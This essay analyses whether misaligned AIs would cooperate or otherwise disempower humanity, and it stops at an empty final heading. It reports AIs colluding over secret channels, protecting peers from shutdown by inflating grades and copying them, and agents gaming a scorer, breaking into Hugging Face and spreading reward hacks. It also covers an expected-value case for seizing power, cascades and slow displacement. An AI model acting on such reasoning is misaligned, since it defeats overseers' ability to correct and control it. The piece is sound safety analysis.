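One way people might play AIs against each other is to reward any AI that exposes a plot. *A Common-Sense Case* compares this to offering an AI two more paperclips today while its peers discuss how to divide the galaxy. But the AI is certain to get the two paperclips, while its share of the galaxy depends on the plot succeeding and its partners honoring the deal. An AI that cares mostly about the near future might well take the paperclips.

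A cleverer reply is that the first secret message the informer reads may be a convincing argument for joining the plot. This could happen, but the AI that sends the message also takes a risk, because it has to reveal the plot before it knows whether the reader is a willing partner, an honest AI or a person pretending to be an AI.

### When is joining a takeover worth it?

An AI's interest in an alliance depends on what else it could do. Carlsmith proposed a framework for this in 2024 and refined it in 2025. It compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best plan for behaving, and has five parts:

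- **The best benign alternative.** How much the AI values what it can get without seizing power.
- **Ambition.** How much it values the power it would hold if it succeeded.
- **Inhibition.** How much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- **Chance of success.** How likely it thinks the plan is to work.
- **Aversion to failure.** How much it dislikes the result of a failed attempt.

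In simplified form, an AI that compares its options by expected value will seize power if

p × V + (1 − p) × F − I > B

where p is the chance of success, V the value of success, F the value of failure, I the cost of overcoming its inhibitions and B the value of the benign alternative. A coalition usually raises p and, because its members have to share, lowers V.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI has no inhibitions and values full control of the world at 100, the benign alternative at 30 and failure at 0. Its chance of taking over is 10% if it acts alone and 80% if it acts with nine equal partners, but with partners it gets only a tenth of the world's resources.

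| Option | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave | | | 30 |
| Try alone | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Join, if value is proportional to resources | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Join, if a tenth of the resources is worth 50 | 80% | 50 | 40 |

Only the last option is better for the AI than behaving. The coalition makes success eight times as likely but cuts each member's share to a tenth, so an AI that always wants more paperclips does slightly worse in the coalition than alone. An AI that mainly wants to survive, keep its goals and run a large research project gets much of what it wants from a tenth of the world. If full control is worth 100, behaving is worth 30 and the coalition has an 80% chance of success, so this AI joins if it values a tenth of the resources at more than 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5, or 37.5% of full control.

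AIs with modest needs are therefore more likely to cooperate against humans than greedy AIs, which find sharing harder. This is a little surprising, because the villain in takeover stories is usually a greedy AI.

Modest needs are also easier to meet peacefully. Cutting this AI's share from the whole world's resources to a tenth halves their value to it. If every further tenfold cut does the same, a hundredth is worth 25. People could raise the value of the benign alternative to 40, matching the coalition, by letting the AI lawfully hold just under 5%. Doing this for all ten AIs would take almost half the world's resources, but if the plot needs all ten, satisfying one or two might be enough to stop it.

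The 40 is also less secure than it looks. Each of these changes, made separately, removes the AI's reason to join:

- It dislikes failure enough to value it at −50. The expected value falls to 30, the same as behaving.
- It has a one in four chance of being on the winning side and then losing its share to its partners. The expected value again falls to 30.
- Each of its nine partners has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot. The plot then stays secret with a probability of 0.95⁹, or about 63%, and the expected value falls to about 25.
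- It would have to do things it dislikes, at a cost of 15. The expected value again falls to 25.

This is why it matters so much whether AIs can verify and bind one another. A reliable joint successor would remove the second problem.

An AI can also come to favor rebellion without any change in the coalition. If it expects its developers to delete it tomorrow, it may value the benign alternative at nearly zero. Both 10 and 8 are now better than that alternative, so even the greedy AI rebels, preferably by itself. How developers treat AIs that have little to look forward to could therefore matter as much as the barriers between those AIs.

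Carlsmith calls the framework far from perfect. It assumes that an AI weighs its options roughly rationally, but an AI might help another out of habit or something like sympathy, without expecting to gain anything.

### What models do in experiments

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith called coordination among AIs a neglected area of research. Researchers have since run several experiments on it, which might measure whether AIs can cooperate when they try (*ability*) or whether they tend to cooperate when nobody has asked them to (*disposition*).

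When AI agents work together on a task that people gave them, this shows only that they can cooperate. It isn't evidence that they want to conspire against humans.

*Colosseum* (2026) gives separate collusion figures for pairs of AI agents prompted to collude and pairs given ordinary prompts. The experiment placed each pair in a group with a common task and gave the two agents a secret channel. In the control condition, all the agents in the group talked on one public channel.

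| Share of models for which | With ordinary prompts | With prompts to collude |
|---|---|---|
| The secret channel gave the pair an advantage over the control | 58% | 79% |
| A judge's score for collusion rose by at least one point | 11% | 79% |

*Colosseum* treats the gap between 58% and 11% as a sign of hidden collusion, in which a pair gains an advantage without giving itself away in conversation. But the 58% could also be mostly chance. The first row counts any advantage above zero, so about half the models would show one even if the secret channel had no effect and the results varied at random. On that reading, the 58% is weak evidence that the models are disposed to collude. The 79% shows that most of them could collude when asked.

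AI agents can also end up working together without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ran two firms that sold the same two products. Each firm gradually withdrew from the product that its competitor could make more cheaply, so the two divided the market. This is bad for customers, but each agent could have arrived at it by noticing what was profitable.

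The same ambiguity affects claims that models favor similar models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites a 2025 study by Papachristou and Yuan, which found that language models forming networks prefer to link to similar models. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) distinguishes two ways this kind of preference could appear in a market. In the weaker form, sellers that run on the same model independently arrive at similar strategies. In the stronger form, they choose a shared strategy, either by agreement or through an understanding they infer from each other's prices. Only the stronger form is cooperation, and a chart of prices may not show which form occurred.

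Different goals seem to weaken teamwork. In *Even More Deception* (2026), researchers had models play a game like Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the rest try to identify them. Models on the hostile team that were given a team goal worked together to deceive the others. Players given the goal of saving themselves focused less on team success and more on their own survival, though they often still recognized that a team win could help them. Some who could investigate others first earned trust with honest reports and then invented evidence against innocent players.

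This fits the view that AIs with separate aims make unreliable partners. However, the setting is a parlor game whose rules reward lying, and the AIs' goals came from the prompt. AIs that acquired their own goals in training might hold them more firmly or more loosely.

### Would a model protect another model?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, would break their instructions to save another AI from shutdown. In a typical scenario, a model grades another AI's work, which deserves to fail, and a failing grade means the other AI will be shut down. The model has information about its past interactions with the other AI but no instruction to protect it.

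All eight models showed some protective behavior toward another AI, such as inflating its grades, interfering with its shutdown or copying it to a safe place. The highest rate was 99%, when the other AI had been a cooperative colleague. Models also protected AIs they recognized as uncooperative, though less often. They resisted their own shutdown more when another AI was present.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, suggests that models don't protect only other AIs. The researchers replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. Across the four models tested this way, the human got about as much protection as the AI had. The behavior therefore looks more like reluctance to get a colleague fired than like AIs siding with each other.

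The replication confirmed that models do more for better colleagues, but it didn't confirm the size of the effect. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same setup, they also got different results, possibly because Google had changed the model. A weaker AI judge scored some of the transcripts in both studies, which adds uncertainty.

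Protection did not consistently increase with ability. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, it tended to decline with size, though unevenly. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 less so. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* doesn't identify a cause, so the behavior of future models is hard to predict.

The results still matter for oversight, because a model that protects another AI out of kindness monitors it as poorly as one that does so under a secret agreement. But kindness that extends to humans gives a model no reason to help take power from them, and might even make it less willing to.

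### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, meaning to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents made contact and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

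Nobody had told the AIs to work together. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved in the permitted way, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. Their aim at Hugging Face was to find clues about the scoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise describes their goal as solving the evaluation tasks.

The agent that had started the main message board was running short of computing budget, so it handed its work to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer then gave out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the agents' organization "a sprawling hierarchy".

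Some agents even risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. The framework suggests that they often sacrificed little by doing so. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and reminded one that it had no score left to lose. The value of the benign alternative for these agents was close to zero, which explains why they had no reason to refuse, but not why they helped. Wijk and colleagues report a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases. If training is the explanation, developers may be teaching this inclination when they teach agents to collaborate, a skill that customers want.

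The agents didn't always coordinate well, and some of their projects broke down into conflict. Although they were copies of one model with a common aim, they needed to verify who had sent a message, because there had been cases of impersonation on the board. Within days, they had developed a way to sign messages cryptographically.

Aschenbrenner objected that AIs in a grand conspiracy would have many chances to slip up or betray one another. These agents had many such chances too, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during the attack soon joined in, even though they realized that it was unethical and outside their task. According to huggingface.wtf's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, three considered warning humans, and METR found no evidence that any agent tried.

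That is some evidence against relying on informers, but a conspiracy would require much more than these agents managed. They had to stay silent for days rather than years, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, about a week after the break-in. The instructions that Wijk and colleagues describe concern the hacking task, so the episode doesn't show what a reward for informing would have done. It is also unclear how many agents declined to take part, since those that never joined the board may never have found it.

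Some of the details could also be wrong. The investigators had six days to examine more than a million entries, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the agents ran on. They warn that it may have overstated how well the agents coordinated, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

A second group of agents suggests that the episode was not a fluke. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to web-search tasks. Its investigators believe that this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They use "collude" to mean cooperating to gain an advantage on a task in a way the developers didn't intend, which is much less serious than plotting against humanity.

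The July agents showed no evident interest in gaining power over anyone. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wanted to alter the record of their actions always said it was because of the automated scorer, never because of humans. The agents also came from one company and mostly from one model, so the episode is better evidence about cooperation between copies than about cooperation between, for example, an American AI and a Chinese one.

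The agents also didn't have to divide the gains, which is the hardest part of any alliance. A trick that fools the scorer works as well for 700 agents as for one, so no agent loses anything by sharing it. Control of the world's factories and computers is different, because whatever one AI takes, the others can't have. Ten AIs with different goals would have to agree on shares before acting against humans, and then trust the strongest of them to keep the agreement after humans had lost.

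## How could AIs that do not cooperate still disempower humanity?

Even if misaligned AIs never agree to cooperate, because they can't trust one another or don't care to try, humans could still lose nearly all their power in at least three ways. A *common cause* could make many systems misaligned at once. A *cascade* could begin when disorder caused by a few AIs makes it worthwhile for others to seize power. *Slow displacement* could leave people without influence once AIs do the work that made people matter to companies and governments.

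### A flaw that many systems share

The common-cause route goes roughly like this:

1. Several developers train their best AIs with similar methods on similar data.
2. Those methods leave the same kind of flaw in each system, and the usual tests miss it.
3. Companies and governments put the systems to work widely, because they look safe.
4. Each AI, for its own ends, takes or keeps some power wherever it happens to work.
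5. People turn to other AIs for help, but most of the capable ones have the flaw too.

The last step distinguishes this from an ordinary series of accidents. When one airline's planes have a bad part, passengers can fly with another airline, but if every manufacturer used that part, they would have no safe planes to switch to.

Some of Carlsmith's reasons for expecting alignment to be hard apply to every developer. Developers search for an AI that scores well and often can't explain how it works inside, whereas engineers design a bridge part by part from principles they understand. Unlike a bridge, a strategically aware AI with bad objectives might also try to look safer than it is.

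He cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to keep simulated organisms from replicating too fast. Ofria's program measured each mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. If two laboratories ran the same flawed test, both might end up with organisms that behave this way, even without any contact between the two populations.

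Safety methods that work only on weaker systems could also stop working at several companies at about the same time. If five companies depend on the same monitoring tool, and their AIs all become too capable for it to monitor in the same year, five systems become dangerous that year without anyone making a new mistake.

In the 2020 essay *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave economic reasons to expect AIs to be similar to one another. Training a leading AI costs far more than running it, so most organizations would rather pay for copies of an existing system than train their own. A rival that did train its own, such as a government wary of foreign models, would probably follow a recipe that had already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers would also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which could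 inherit its predecessor's flaws. Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist side by side.

One commenter on the essay objected that developers using the same algorithms could still fine-tune their systems on very different data, and that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly directs it to a task and doesn't change whether it is trying to do what people want. Several companies have since built their own leading models, so the argument now depends more on how similar their methods are than on everyone using one system.

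Hubinger also expected similar AIs to cooperate easily. The commenter replied that humans are built alike too, and still fail to strike bargains. Whether Hubinger or the commenter is right, AIs could still disempower humanity through a common cause, because selfish copies share a flaw even if they are rivals.

### What a common cause does to the odds

Imagine ten leading AI systems, each with a 40% chance of being misaligned, and suppose that humans lose if at least eight of them are. If the failures are independent, like ten tosses of a weighted coin, the chance of losing is small:

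P(8) + P(9) + P(10) = 1.06% + 0.16% + 0.01% ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose the ten systems all depend on whether developers have solved alignment. There is a 37.5% chance that they haven't, in which case each system has a 90% chance of being misaligned. If they have, each system's chance is 10%. Taken alone, each system is exactly as risky as before:

0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.40

But the failures are now correlated. The chance that at least eight systems are misaligned is about 93% if alignment is unsolved and less than one in a million if it is solved. Since the probability that alignment is unsolved is 0.375, humans lose with a probability of about 0.375 × 0.93, or 35%.

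The table adds a weaker common cause, in which a bad world and a good world are equally likely, and each system has a 60% chance of being misaligned in the bad world and a 20% chance in the good one. It also shows what happens if just two misaligned systems can beat humans.

| How the failures are linked | Humans lose if at least eight are misaligned | Humans lose if at least two are misaligned |
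|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.2% | 95% |
| Weak common cause | 8.4% | 81% |
| Strong common cause | 35% | 54% |
| Perfect correlation: all ten or none | 40% | 40% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the systems do not communicate with each other in any row. Someone who thinks only a conspiracy could turn eight of ten systems against people is in effect using the top row, where this almost never happens by chance. A shared technical failure makes it about 28 times as likely, and even the weak common cause makes it about seven times as likely.

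The last column shows the opposite effect. If two rogue systems are enough to defeat humanity, people are better off when failures are correlated, because there is then a fair chance that no system is misaligned. Correlation makes things worse only when humans can cope with a few failures but not with many. Carlsmith's uncoordinated case mostly fits this description, because each AI is too weak to win alone and humans start out with help from the aligned ones.

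The calculation covers only the sub-claim that most of the best systems are misaligned, and leaves the rest of the aggregation step open.

### How alike are today's models?

Nobody can yet observe how often highly capable AIs seek power, but several groups have measured how often current ones cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

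The rates for 20 models run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The rates were 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 16.6% to 44.1% for four open-weight models, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

This spread is evidence against near-identical behavior. In the ten-system example, there is an 82% chance that between three and seven systems are misaligned if failures are independent. The chance is only 7% under the strong common cause, which tends to make almost all the systems good or almost all of them bad. A mixed result is therefore about twelve times as likely if failures are independent.

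That factor needs a heavy discount before it is applied to the aggregation step. Cheating is not power-seeking, and an agent that fakes a result to finish a job may have no interest in controlling anything afterward. There is some connection between the two, since Faisal mentions research Anthropic published in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But the problem Carlsmith fears might appear only in systems much more capable than these. The spread also includes weak models, while the aggregation step depends mainly on the strongest.

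Rates can also change quickly within one company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. Because the tests are small, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact ranking of models means little. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

Other tests suggest a tendency that nearly all models share to different degrees. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking exercises with strict rules about what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to break the rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This range is much narrower than Gray Swan's, but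 it covers only two companies.

Some models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, others by attacking systems that weren't the target, and others by probing the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, and AISI infers that the details of training matter a great deal. This supports the commenter who doubted that similar algorithms would produce similar alignment.

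Kouremetis (2026, *Every Model Cheats*) tested 22 models on another set of hacking tasks, and all but one cheated under ordinary instructions. Progressively stricter prompts cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of the models cheat more. The same remedy may therefore not work on every model, even when nearly all of them share the tendency.

Comparing how often two models fail can miss whether they fail on the same occasions. If two guards each fall asleep one night in ten, the building is unprotected only on nights when both are asleep, which could be none or as many as one in ten. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time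 if each question had four options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

This is a bigger problem for correction than the cheating rates, because people who use one company's AI to check another's rely on the two having different blind spots. However, a wrong answer to a test question is an error of knowledge, and models could share many such errors while having different aims.

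### Shared training text

Most language models learn from much the same public internet text, which includes a lot of writing about AIs that lie, scheme and escape. If models pick up expectations about their own behavior from this writing, companies that share no code could still be giving their systems the same harmful tendencies.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They then described situations in which an AI has to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

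| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary web text plus about 1% on AIs behaving badly | 51% |
| Ordinary web text plus about 1% on AIs behaving well | 9% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is direct evidence for a common cause, because other developers probably also use the text that the researchers removed. The evidence that stories about bad AIs do lasting harm is weaker. On questions about situations that the added stories didn't cover, the model trained on extra misbehavior did no worse than the ordinary model, at 40% each. After the researchers gave all the models the same further training in helpfulness and safety, the model trained on extra misbehavior did better than the ordinary one.

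The benefit of the good examples lasted through the further training. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Training text that many systems share can therefore make them behave better as well as worse. If every developer added a little text about well-behaved AIs, all their systems might improve at once, while losing at most four percentage points on ordinary tests of ability.

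Small models' choices between two options are weak evidence of how an AI that runs a power grid would behave. Tice and colleagues also compared models from a single training process, so their results show that shared text *can* push systems in the same direction but do not measure how strongly it links the systems of rival companies. Together with the cheating tests, these results fit the weak common cause in the table better than they fit independence or near-perfect correlation. They provide little evidence about whether the link will strengthen as systems become more capable.

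### Disorder that spreads

In the cascade, many AIs are already prone to seek power but behave well because misbehaving wouldn't benefit them. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes such a world, and Carlsmith borrowed his crisis scenario from it. Training selects systems that perform well, and some may perform well because they want influence and good work is the best way to get it. While people are firmly in control, these systems are hard to tell from honest ones.

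In Christiano's scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack strikes, and a few automated systems go wrong, which deepens the crisis. Other systems then face conditions unlike any in their training, and some of them fail too. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure and thought people might not be able to recover from it if society already depended on these systems.

A system that fails only because conditions are strange is malfunctioning, like a self-driving car that brakes for its own shadow. Such failures don't count as misaligned power-seeking, but they can cause confusion. If another system takes advantage of that confusion, it is seeking power, and its behavior does count.

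In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) explains why AIs that had behaved well might start to misbehave. He imagines a world where AIs run factories and data centers, write most code, make most trades and do most of the work of monitoring other AIs. If one of them misbehaves, the others stop it or alert people, so each AI has good reason to behave as long as it expects the others to. But an AI that expects most of the others to misbehave loses that reason, because it expects nobody to stop it. Either situation can sustain itself, much as citizens may obey an unpopular government for decades and then overthrow it in a week.

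A hot war could push the world from one situation to the other by making problems harder to notice and fix. The change could also happen gradually. A few AIs act strangely, which makes humans look a little less in control, so more AIs decide that it is time to act, and humans look weaker still. Christiano adds that the easier it would be for the AIs to overpower people, the fewer of them it would take to start this process.

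In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied riots with a model that shows how sensitive a cascade can be. Suppose ten AIs differ in how much disorder they need to see before a grab for power looks worthwhile. One will move even if no other has, another will move once one has, a third once two have, and so on up to an AI that waits for nine. The first AI's move prompts the second to follow, then the third, until all ten have moved.

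If the AI that was waiting for one other waited for two instead, the boldest AI would move, no others would follow, and people would deal with a single incident. The two groups of AIs are almost identical, and testing each AI alone in calm conditions would reveal only the boldest one in either group. So a long quiet period is weak evidence that a cascade can't happen. People also may not need to fix every system, since making the right AI more cautious was enough to prevent the cascade in this example.

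Carlsmith doubted that many AIs would seek power at the same moment without coordinating. In a cascade they don't have to, because they act in sequence, each responding to what it sees in the world. Christiano's version sometimes involves cooperation, though. He describes the AIs as effectively coordinating, and suggests that they might deliberately tell one another when a takeover is likely to succeed. Those messages would put the case closer to a rebellion. In an uncoordinated cascade, the AIs respond only to events they observe, without messaging one another.

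Small failures might not warn people in time. Like Carlsmith, Christiano worries that AIs penalized for small offenses may learn only to avoid getting caught. He adds that they might conclude "if we're going to do something bad, it's got to be bigger". Training would then remove the AIs that cause early, containable incidents and leave the patient ones. Christiano says he doesn't know whether AIs would learn this or learn to behave well.

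He presented all this as speculative and considered the outcomes plausible, at tens of percent. In early 2023 he also thought that people would probably be fine if every deep-learning system turned on them at once. That is less reassuring now that AIs do far more of the world's work, though they are still far from running most factories and wars.

### Do AI agents copy one another's misconduct?

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a small-scale form of contagion in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed and only forbidden tricks could pass. In the main model tested, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

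Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents did not recruit each other, and an agent gained nothing from its neighbor's cheating except an example to follow.

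Catching the cheats didn't fully stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat. Warnings worked better, with cheating reaching 12% instead of 30% when honest agents in the networks announced that the test was faulty.

The experiments are better evidence for imitation than for the strategic reasoning in Christiano's cascade, because these agents were copying a method or inferring what the group allows, not judging that humans had lost control. The rule-breaking also did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

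A network that mixed suggestible agents with more resistant ones might stop a cascade of cheating early, which is one practical benefit of low correlation between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid mentions another study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it would be unwise to assume that any one company's models will always resist.

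### Slow displacement

The remaining route needs no crisis. In its general form:

1. AIs do some job better or more cheaply than people, and organizations that use them beat those that don't.
2. People lose the job, and with it some income, skill and bargaining power.
3. Companies and governments depend less on people, so they have less reason to serve them.
4. Decisions become too fast and complicated for people to check.
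5. When people want to reverse course, they no longer have the means.

Christiano's 2019 essay describes an early version of this scenario, separate from the crisis. In it, AIs become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, and the measures gradually stop matching what people want. A police department asks for less crime and gets fewer *reported* crimes. An investor sees her wealth grow on paper while her real control over anything shrinks. For a while people can correct the measures, but eventually they can no longer work out what is going wrong, and human reasoning loses its influence over society's direction.

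Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a scenario in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies adopt software that helps managers make profitable decisions, then find that it can replace the managers. Automated companies close deals faster than their competitors, so they trade more and more with each other. Eventually, the companies that supply materials, energy, construction and manufacturing form a "production web" that can run without buying anything from people or selling anything to them.

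At first the web makes many people rich. Regulators struggle to tell whether it is good for humanity because the companies move so quickly and produce so much that people like. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing production at humanity's expense, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them. The machines then gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No company plans this, and all of them compete with one another throughout.

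Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the idea to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, who may stop paying, fighting or working if it mistreats them badly enough. Voting and consumer choice give people further influence. If AIs generate the revenue, staff the offices and fight the wars, the government no longer needs people's cooperation, and their votes may influence it less as a result.

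Losses in one area can also worsen losses in another. Companies that no longer employ many people can lobby for laws that favor automation, and AI-made culture can make those laws seem natural. People who try to defend their place through politics may have already lost the economic power that gave them influence there.

All three stories are weakest at the last step, where people can't reverse course. People would still own many of the companies, and owners can profit from work they don't do or understand. Voters could tax automated firms and share out the proceeds, or reserve some decisions for humans. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly say that delegating work to AIs doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective rights to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who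 expects slow displacement to disempower people permanently therefore has to explain why all of these would fail permanently, even though people would have years to notice the process. The usual explanation is competition, because each country or company may fear falling behind if it slows down alone.

### When displacement is no longer power-seeking

Carlsmith's argument only partly covers slow displacement, because he counts only power that misaligned AIs seek. Whether a case counts depends on whether the AI would resist if people took the job back, as with the AI in charge of a company's purchasing.

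Suppose a shipping company wants to put human managers back in charge. The AI gives up control at once, but the company changes its mind because it would go bankrupt without the AI. Competition stops the switch in this case, and no AI has sought power, even if people have little left to decide.

| Story | Inside the aggregation step? |
|---|---|
| Christiano's bad measures | Only if AIs gain or keep power to protect their scores. An AI that simply improves the wrong number is misaligned but not power-seeking. |
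| Critch's production web | Probably not at the beginning, when companies choose to automate. Yes at the end, if misaligned AIs defend the factories against people who try to shut them. |
| Kulveit and colleagues' loss of human roles | Not if AIs do what their owners ask. Yes for whatever part of the loss comes from AIs that seek power separately. |

Many real cases would be ambiguous. An AI that recommends giving more work to AIs might be offering honest business advice or looking after itself, and its owners might get the same advice either way.

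Slow displacement can also fail Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires misaligned power-seeking to cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Output and profits might rise every year, and people might live comfortably, while AIs quietly made themselves impossible to remove. If nobody could point to a trillion dollars of harm before humans lost control, the fourth premise would be false, and the product of the six premises would leave out a case in which misaligned AIs had ended up with the power.

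## Would rivalry among AIs keep humans in power?

Powerful agents with bad aims already exist, and other powerful agents usually keep them in check. In his 2021 review, Aschenbrenner gave the example of China, which many people consider badly misaligned. He wrote that it has the combined brainpower of 1.4 billion people, controls the world's second-largest military and probably seeks power. He was worried about China but expected competition to restrain it. Amazon's aims also differ from humanity's, he wrote, but laws and markets more or less steer it toward serving people. He expected similar forces to hold back a misaligned AI.

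But when the United States and China check each other, humans hold the power whichever side gains. Both countries also consist of people and depend on their work. Their rivalry is good evidence that competitors can stop any one of them from ruling everyone, but much weaker evidence that competition protects outsiders weaker than all of them.

Carlsmith replied with a toy example in which the balance of power leaves humans out. Several very powerful AIs, none of them conscious, each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They are about equally strong, so none can conquer the rest, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. The AIs keep each other in check perfectly, but the future is still full of clicks that nobody wants.

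Rivalry therefore protects humans only if they stay competitive themselves, which Carlsmith thought could happen in two cases:

- **Case A.** People can build aligned APS systems that keep up with any misaligned ones in use.
- **Case B.** People can't build them, but other advantages, such as control of computing power, let them keep up anyway.

### Case A: keeping up with aligned AIs

Case A depends on the alignment tax, and a tax that slows growth is much worse than a one-time loss of power. Suppose aligned AIs hold 60% of all power and misaligned AIs hold 40%. If safety work reduces the aligned AIs' power by a tenth once, their share drops to about 57% and stays there as long as both groups then grow at the same rate. If safety work instead slows their growth to 20% a year while misaligned AIs grow by 40% a year, the aligned share falls to about 24% after ten years and 6% after twenty.

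A safety method that developers have to reinvent for every new generation of AI could impose the second kind of tax. Governments could offset it by fining careless developers or holding them liable for the risks they create. But these penalties would have to work in every country with leading developers, or the fastest-growing AIs might come from somewhere else.

### Case B: keeping up without aligned AIs

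Aschenbrenner had high hopes for control of computing power, because AIs run on physical chips. If an AI started wreaking havoc, he suggested, the US Navy could intercept shipments of chips and missiles could destroy its data centers. Carlsmith agreed that dependence on large amounts of computing power would make the biggest AI projects easier to track, but he doubted that people could control it so easily:

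- Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained AI might be dangerous with a small fraction of the world's supply.
- The AI could buy or steal computing power, persuade people to provide it, or find ways to need less.
- The dangerous work might be going on inside a respected company or a government, and officials might not be sure enough of the danger to attack it.
- Computing power is worth less to people who have no aligned AI to run on it.

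People might also set misaligned AIs against one another. Aschenbrenner thought that even if alignment was hard, it would be fairly easy to tell an American military AI to fight a Chinese one. Carlsmith wasn't convinced, because the AI's owners would have to control its opportunities and incentives well enough to get the fight they wanted, which is close to solving alignment. They would also want their AI to win, so they would be tempted to give it more freedom, resources and ability, and an AI strong enough to defeat its rival may also be strong enough to take power from its owners.

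Even if Carlsmith is right that case B is mostly a temporary fix, a temporary fix may be enough. If people's other advantages last fifteen years and learning to build competitive aligned AIs takes ten, people move from case B to case A five years before those advantages run out. If the advantages last only three years, they run out before people reach case A. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long the advantages will last and how long the learning will take, and neither man gave a figure for either.

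### How many aligned AIs would be enough?

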